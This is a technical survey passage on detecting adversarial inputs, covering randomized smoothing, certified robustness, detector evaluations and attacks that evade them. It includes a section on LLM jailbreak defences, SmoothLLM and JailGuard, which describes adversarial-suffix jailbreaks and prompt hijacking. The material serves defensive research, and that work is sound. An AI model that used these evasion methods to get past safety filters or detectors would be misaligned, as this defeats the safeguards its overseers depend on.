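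Their explanation for why the method works is also doubtful. They added the same noise to a clean image and to an adversarial perturbation alone, and found that it obscured the perturbation far more. But noise of a given strength obscures any faint pattern more than it obscures a strong one. The noisy image still contains the full perturbation, so they can't conclude from this comparison that noise disables it.

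The paper claims that nobody can craft an adaptive attack against the method because it is difficult to create an attack that resists noise, but it reports no attempt to create one. It also doesn't cite the log-odds test or the attacks by Hosseini and colleagues (2019) and Tramèr and colleagues (2020), which defeated that test with inputs that resisted noise. Those attacks refute the general argument that noise prevents adaptation, although they were tested on small photographs with ten classes and so don't prove that the radiology detector would fail. A two-class classifier does, however, give an attacker fewer outputs to imitate.

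### Altering a prompt and comparing the responses

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past this training, and some attacks create one by adding a string of apparently meaningless characters to a request. Robey, Wong and colleagues observed in *SmoothLLM* (2023) that these strings are fragile. On Vicuna, an openly available model, changing a tenth of the characters could reduce the attack's success rate from 98% to a few per cent or less.

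SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, randomly alters a share of the characters in each and sends all the copies to the model. A separate program classifies each response as harmful or harmless. The defence then returns a response from the majority group, much as Cao and Gong's region-based classifier uses the most common label among noisy copies of an image. The default threshold is therefore half the responses for every attack.

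When SmoothLLM randomly replaced characters in more than six copies of the prompt, the success rate of the main attack fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. SmoothLLM was less effective against jailbreaks written in ordinary language. It only halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4, perhaps because these jailbreaks depend more on the meaning of the request than on its exact spelling.

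Robey and colleagues do not report a false positive rate. Their defence can give ordinary users worse answers, because the model reads damaged text. With 20 copies of each prompt and 5% of the characters altered in each copy, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant that answers the unaltered prompt if the vote is favourable avoided such a loss on another test. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) addressed the same problem by using changes that preserve the prompt's meaning.

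The theoretical guarantee for SmoothLLM assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k characters of the added string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested two models with seven billion parameters and found that this assumption rarely holds in practice. They replace it with the assumption that such an altered jailbreak succeeds with probability at most ε. The chance that one altered copy is harmless is then at least

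(1 − ε) · P(at least k changes fall within the added string)

In their worked example, ε is 5%, k is 6, and the defence changes 24 of 240 characters. The added string makes up 100 of the 240. The bound is about 93% per copy. Since a tied vote counts as safe, two independent copies would give 99.5%, though Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten.

That guarantee is weaker than it appears, because they estimate ε from a success rate averaged over many prompts. If 5% of jailbreaks survived every change and the rest survived none, the average would also be 5%, but adding more copies wouldn't help against the survivors. The revised guarantee also doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defence. Robey and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM and found it no stronger than attacks on an undefended model. This supports the defence, but the stand-in may have been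 a poor guide to the real system.

*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares the responses with one another instead of judging each for harm. The premise is that attack prompts come from careful templates or long searches, so small changes break them and the responses diverge, while responses to ordinary prompts stay similar. The comparison also covers hijacking, where hidden instructions make a model do a different task and the response may look harmless, such as when a spam filter answers "not spam" because the message contained an instruction to do so.

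By default, JailGuard creates eight variants of a prompt, using combinations of 18 kinds of change to text or images, and flags the prompt if the model's responses differ by more than a threshold. Zhang and colleagues selected the combinations on a development set and tested them on data covering 15 types of attack. Overall accuracy was 86.1% for text and 82.9% for images, and fewer than 20% of harmless inputs were wrongly flagged. Four variants worked almost as well as eight. Zhang and colleagues warn that the detector may fail on unfamiliar attacks and recommend tuning it for each system. Their experiments used GPT-3.5 and MiniGPT-4, and the SmoothLLM experiments used models of similar age, so the results are a poor guide to how well either method would work on language models in use in 2026.

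### Which evaluations tell the most

SmoothLLM has the strongest evaluation of these tests because its developers tested it with attacks that took the defence into account, and another team later examined its central assumption. The word-removal detector has the next strongest. It kept most of its detection rate on unfamiliar attacks and classifiers, but none of those attacks was designed to evade it. JailGuard covers the widest range of attacks, but its developers tuned it on known types. Mutation testing needs no attacked images to set its threshold, but its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is too high for most uses. Noise flooding was tested with only one attack on one classifier.

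The radiology detector has the best combination of detection and false positive rates, but its claim of security has the least support. In 2019, the log-odds test had even better rates on its largest CIFAR-10 network, and its developers had at least tried to defeat it, but logit matching later evaded it completely.

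## What stability under noise can and cannot prove

A classifier's prediction for an image is stable if nearly every noisy copy of the image gets the same label. Stability does not prove that nobody has tampered with the image. The adversarial inputs from logit matching were stable, and clean photographs near a decision boundary can be unstable. The value of a noise-based detector therefore depends on how well stability predicts whether an image has been tampered with.

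A theorem shows that if a clean image and an altered copy both have predictions that are stable under noise, and those predictions differ, the two images must be at least a certain distance apart. For the weak noise that most detectors use, this distance is much smaller than the changes an attacker can make.

### A guarantee for the vote

Randomized smoothing replaces a classifier's answer with a vote among noisy copies of the input, like region-based classification but with Gaussian noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change to the input the winning class must survive. If the noise has standard deviation σ per pixel value and the winning class has probability p under noise, the vote gives the same answer everywhere within the L2 distance

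R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the certified radius R is 0.58. The theorem holds for any classifier, including networks of any size.

To see why it holds, suppose an attacker shifts the input by δ. The noisy copies shift with it, and some of them leave the region that the classifier labels "cat". The defender knows only that this region held a share p of the original copies. The region that loses the most copies is one with a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and it keeps a share of

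Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

The worst case is the flat boundary from the earlier linear calculation, and a region of any other shape keeps at least as many copies. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, at least 90.8% of the copies are still classified as cat after a shift of 0.25, and at least 62.8% after a shift of 0.5. Cat cannot lose its majority before a shift of 0.58. Because the worst case is a flat boundary, the certified radius for a linear classifier with two classes equals the true distance to the boundary.

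Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1% chance of certifying too large a radius. This took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Even if all 256 copies in the log-odds test were assigned the same class, the defender could establish only that p ≥ 97.3% at the same confidence, which gives a radius of 1.93σ. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses a proxy that needs less computation and is calibrated to limit how often it approves an input whose prediction can change. The proxy rejects more inputs as the radius grows.

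The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, which computers don't provide. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (2022) constructs a two-class classifier that exploits rounding errors. The classifier labels 1,000 CIFAR-10 images correctly with a certified radius of 3, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest developer could use such a classifier to mislead a certification agency. The paper also gives a correction that needs almost no extra computation.

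### How far apart two stable inputs must be

Consider a detector that accepts an input only if its predicted class has a probability of at least p under noise. Suppose it accepts a clean photograph as a cat and an altered copy of it as a dog. The vote must then answer "cat" everywhere within R of the clean photograph and "dog" everywhere within R of the altered one. If the two images were less than 2R apart, the point halfway between them would need both answers. Therefore

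‖x′ − x‖ ≥ 2σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

If the detector accepts a clean image with the right label, no perturbation shorter than this bound can make it accept a wrong label, however much the attacker knows. The bound is exact in the linear model, because an adversarial input needs a perturbation twice as long as the smallest successful one to be as stable as its original.

The guarantee does not stop an attacker from causing false alarms. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly shorter than R can bring the vote so close to a tie that the system usually gives no answer. This matters if the attacker gains from having genuine inputs rejected.

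For weak noise, the bound is very small. With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.99 it is 0.047, while a budget of 8/255 per value allows an L2 length of 1.74 on CIFAR-10, about 37 times as much. He and colleagues measured an average length of 0.18 for Carlini-Wagner perturbations on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, so even an attack that minimises its changes usually exceeds 0.047. At this noise level, the theorem mostly rules out perturbations that are too small to fool the classifier.

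Sampling is also a practical problem, because to establish p ≥ 0.99 with 99.9% confidence, the detector needs at least 688 noisy copies, all of which must receive the same label.

### The cost of stronger noise

The bound grows in proportion to σ. To cover the full length of 1.74 with p = 0.99, σ would have to be about 0.37, or 95 pixel levels. Noise this strong hides much of what distinguishes one class from another. It also produces images unlike those an ordinary network is trained on, so Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on noisy images. Accuracy still fell as σ increased.

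The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The column for radius 0 shows the plain accuracy of the vote. The other columns show the share of test images that the vote labels correctly with a certified radius of at least the stated value.

| σ | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 83% | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 61% | 42% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
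| 0.5 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

A detector that accepts only inputs with a certified radius of at least 0.5 is safe against perturbations of up to 1.0, because regions certified for different labels can't overlap. On these networks, it would accept and correctly label at most 43% of clean images. To be safe up to 1.74, it would have to require a radius of 0.87, which only 22% to 32% of clean images reach. The larger guarantee covers every change that a limit of 8/255 per value allows and many it forbids, so it is stricter than necessary against an attacker held to that limit.

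Larger photographs tolerate stronger noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that doubling an image's width and height can double the certified radius, because the defender can average each block of four pixels, which halves the noise. This gives the defender no relative advantage against an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to a fixed limit, because the maximum L2 length of the attacker's change also doubles. On ImageNet, a limit of 2/255 per pixel value allows a change of length 3.04, and at most 29% of images had the right label and a certified radius of half that length. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) cites a proof that certifying large images can require so much noise that the classifier becomes trivial.

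Training on noisy images doesn't produce the guarantee by itself. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) reports that adding random noise during training had little effect on how easily attacks succeeded. The largest noise removed some of the smallest successful perturbations but also significantly lowered accuracy. Randomized smoothing protects a classifier by also taking a vote among its predictions for strongly noisy copies of each image during use.

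Later methods certify more images. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) uses stronger noise for some pixels than for others, and reports 97% certified accuracy on MNIST at an equivalent radius of 2.25. With uneven noise, the certified region extends further in some directions than in others, so an attacker can choose a direction in which it is short. MNIST images are also far easier to classify than photographs.

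### Why the log-odds test has no such guarantee

The theorem is about the share of noisy copies assigned to a class, which always lies between 0 and 1. The log-odds test uses average logits, which have no upper limit and can change by any amount over a short distance. Scaling up all of a network's logits scales up every log-odds shift but leaves every vote and certified radius unchanged. The test also compares the noisy logits with the noise-free ones, and the theorem does not limit how fast the noise-free logits change.

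A small log-odds shift doesn't imply a stable prediction either. An input just past a flat decision boundary passes the test, even though noise may change its label almost half the time.

Averaging softmax probabilities instead of logits would restore the guarantee. Cohen and colleagues mention a later, more general result for any function with values between 0 and 1. If h̄(x) is the function's average under Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Suppose the average probability of cat is at least p for the clean photograph, and the average probability of dog is at least p for the altered one. The cat average then falls from at least p to at most 1 − p, so the images must again be at least 2σΦ⁻¹(p) apart. But this would be a different test, because probabilities don't show the excess confidence that made many PGD inputs easy to detect.

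### Wrong labels with strong certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, made images that a smoothed classifier labelled wrongly and certified anyway. Their Shadow Attack has no fixed perturbation budget. Instead, it looks for large changes that people are unlikely to notice, such as a smooth darkening of part of a photograph. It minimises

average loss over noisy copies + λ₁ · colour change + λ₂ · roughness + λ₃ · channel difference

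The average loss is the cross-entropy for a chosen wrong class, so this part is an attack averaged over noise. The colour-change penalty limits the average change in red, green and blue. The roughness penalty keeps changes to neighbouring pixels similar. The third penalty favours equal changes in all three colours, which make a pixel lighter or darker without changing its hue.

Ghiasi and colleagues ran their attack for 300 steps, averaging over 400 noisy copies of the image. On CIFAR-10 they tried every wrong class as the target and kept the best result. The full attack succeeded on every image for which the smoothed classifier gave an answer, and a version restricted to grey changes succeeded on 98.5%. The table gives the average certified radii.

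| Dataset | σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels of attacked images had larger certified radii on average than the labels of natural images at every noise level. A detector that flagged small radii would probably flag more natural images than attacked ones. Ghiasi and colleagues describe the same pattern for ImageNet, but their figures show it only at σ = 0.25, and only barely. At the two higher noise levels, attacked images had clearly smaller radii. They tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes on ImageNet, so a longer search might have found larger radii.

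These results are consistent with the theorem. A certified radius of 0.65 means that the vote gives the same answer for every image within 0.65 of the altered one. The original image lies outside that region. If it has a certified radius of 0.47 for the correct class, the two images must be at least 1.12 apart. The attack succeeds because a smooth change can have a large L2 length and still look harmless, so the usual measure of distance is a poor guide to what people notice.

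Certificates obtained without noise have the same weakness. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, a method that computes limits on how far a bounded change can move a network's output. On CIFAR-10 networks trained for changes of up to 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a wrong label and a certificate, while about 28% of natural images received the right label and a certificate.

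*Et Tu Certifications* (2023) makes the more general point that a certificate doesn't show whether someone has already compromised an input. A certificate would still expose an attack that stops exactly on the boundary, because the radius there is zero, which would probably lead to an inspection. *Position* (2025) notes that when an altered image has a wrong but certified label, the certificate measures the distance back to the true class. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the radius certified for the wrong class as a measure of an attack's strength.

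### Turning a detector into a classifier

The theorem covers one kind of noise check. Tramèr's result in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* applies to every detector, whatever it measures. He calls a detector robust on an image at distance ε if it accepts the clean image with the right label, and if it either flags or correctly labels every altered copy within ε. From such a detector, he constructs a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at ε/2:

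1. Run the detector on the input. If it accepts the input, return its label.
2. If it flags the input, search for an image within ε/2 that it accepts, and return the label of that image.
3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

Suppose the detector is robust on a cat photograph at 8/255 and an attacker changes the photograph by up to 4/255. If the detector flags the result, the search must succeed, because the original photograph is within 4/255 and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image first, but any image it finds is within 4/255 of the altered photograph, and so within 8/255 of the original. The detector therefore labels it a cat.

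The argument uses only the triangle inequality, so it works for any proper distance measure. Tramèr compares it to the standard result that an error-correcting code able to detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. The argument doesn't apply to adversarial patches if their size is measured by the number of neighbouring pixels changed, because that measure violates the triangle inequality.

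The resulting classifier is impractical because step 2 requires searching a vast number of images for one that a neural network accepts, but it needs no more training data than the detector. Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robustness more than a shortage of computation does. On CIFAR-10, for instance, adversarial training already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images but does much worse on new ones. If a detector implies a classifier far better than any known one, either the detector's developers have made a breakthrough without noticing or their evaluation was too weak. Tramèr considers a weak evaluation more likely but does not claim to have proved it.

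He applied this check to 14 published detectors. For each, he estimated the robust accuracy its results implied by subtracting the false positive rate, the share of attacks missed and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For 12 of the 14, the estimate at ε was higher than the best known accuracy of a classifier at ε/2. One CIFAR-10 detector's results implied 75% accuracy against L2 perturbations of 1.45, where the best classifier reached 30%.

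The log-odds test was one of the two exceptions. Tramèr credits it with at least 66% at 8/255, below the 79% accuracy of the best classifier at 4/255. The 66% must reflect the attacker who knew about the noise, because the wide ResNet's results against ordinary PGD in the original evaluation would give 100 − 0.2 − 0.9 − 3.8 = 95.1%, far above 79%. The check would have raised doubts about the main results but not about those against the noise-aware attacker. Logit matching later reduced the detection rate to zero, so a claim that passes the check can still be badly wrong.

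At a budget of 26/255, the detector by Yu and colleagues had weak worst-case results on ImageNet, but they were still slightly better than anything known. They implied an accuracy of at least 7%, while the best classifier at half that budget reached only 5%. The detector later failed completely.

The reduction also works in reverse, turning a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector flags an input if the classifier gives any image within ε/2 of it a different label, so it also flags clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. A certified classifier makes this detector practical, because the detector can flag every input without a certificate. The noise check with a threshold on p is a detector of this kind, so its guarantee extends to 2R.

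For certified defences, published results closely match the reduction. One classifier had a certified accuracy of 39% at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and a separate detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice these budgets, the figures were 33% and 32%. The option to reject inputs thus seems to let a defence withstand about twice the budget at similar accuracy.

### The log-odds test on an adversarially trained classifier

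Tramèr and colleagues thought logit matching would probably fail on an adversarially trained network, because earlier work had found it hard to give an image the logits of another class on such networks. They left it as an exercise for readers to find out how well the log-odds test works on a robust classifier and whether there is a better attack on the combination, such as one that uses s₂ directly. There appears to be no published answer as of October 2026.

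*Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (2021) finds that adversarial inputs can themselves be vulnerable to perturbation, and uses this to improve adversarially trained classifiers. Its method, Hedge Defense, perturbs each input by attacking all the classes at once, then classifies the result. This suggests that some of this fragility remains after adversarial training. But the method uses directed changes instead of random noise, and it corrects labels without identifying which inputs are adversarial.

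The test may well do better on an adversarially trained network. On the one that He and colleagues attacked, the linear calculation implies that an attacker would need nearly the whole perturbation budget to make an adversarial image as stable as a clean one, and so may be unable to do it.

But an attacker may not need to match the logits of clean images. Paiton and colleagues measured flatter decision boundaries after adversarial training, so an input that has only just crossed the boundary could pass the log-odds test. The detector would then also have to require a minimum lead or a stable vote, and it would flag some clean images too, because adversarially trained classifiers tend to be less confident.

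An attack suited to the combination would target the quantity that the test measures, the largest value of s₁ + s₂ over all classes. It could search for an image that the classifier mislabels and that keeps this value below the threshold. This is a looser constraint than logit matching, which fixes every logit. If fooling the classifier and fooling the test conflict, Bryniarski and colleagues' method of working on one goal at a time might help.

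Ghiasi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence from running the Shadow Attack on a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that was also adversarially trained. At σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.60 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked ones. So adversarial training doesn't prevent stable wrong predictions if the attacker can make large changes, though it may still prevent them when changes are kept within 8/255.

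Adding a defence to an adversarially trained network can also make it less robust, as Tramèr and colleagues found with many defences. One defence, which replaced the network's activation function, had a reported accuracy of 50.0% under attack, but they reduced this to 0.16%. The log-odds test is less risky because it leaves the network unchanged and can do harm only through false alarms.

Tramèr's reduction leaves room for a real gain from the log-odds test. Roth and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55.2% under PGD at 8/255 for their adversarially trained wide ResNet. If the test raised this to 70%, the implied classifier at 4/255 would still be less accurate than the best known one, which reaches 79%. The same network was 87.3% accurate on clean images, so the attack made it misclassify about 32 more images in every 100. With a false positive rate of 5%, the test would have to detect as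 many as 16% of those images, against an attacker who knows about it, to make up for its false alarms.
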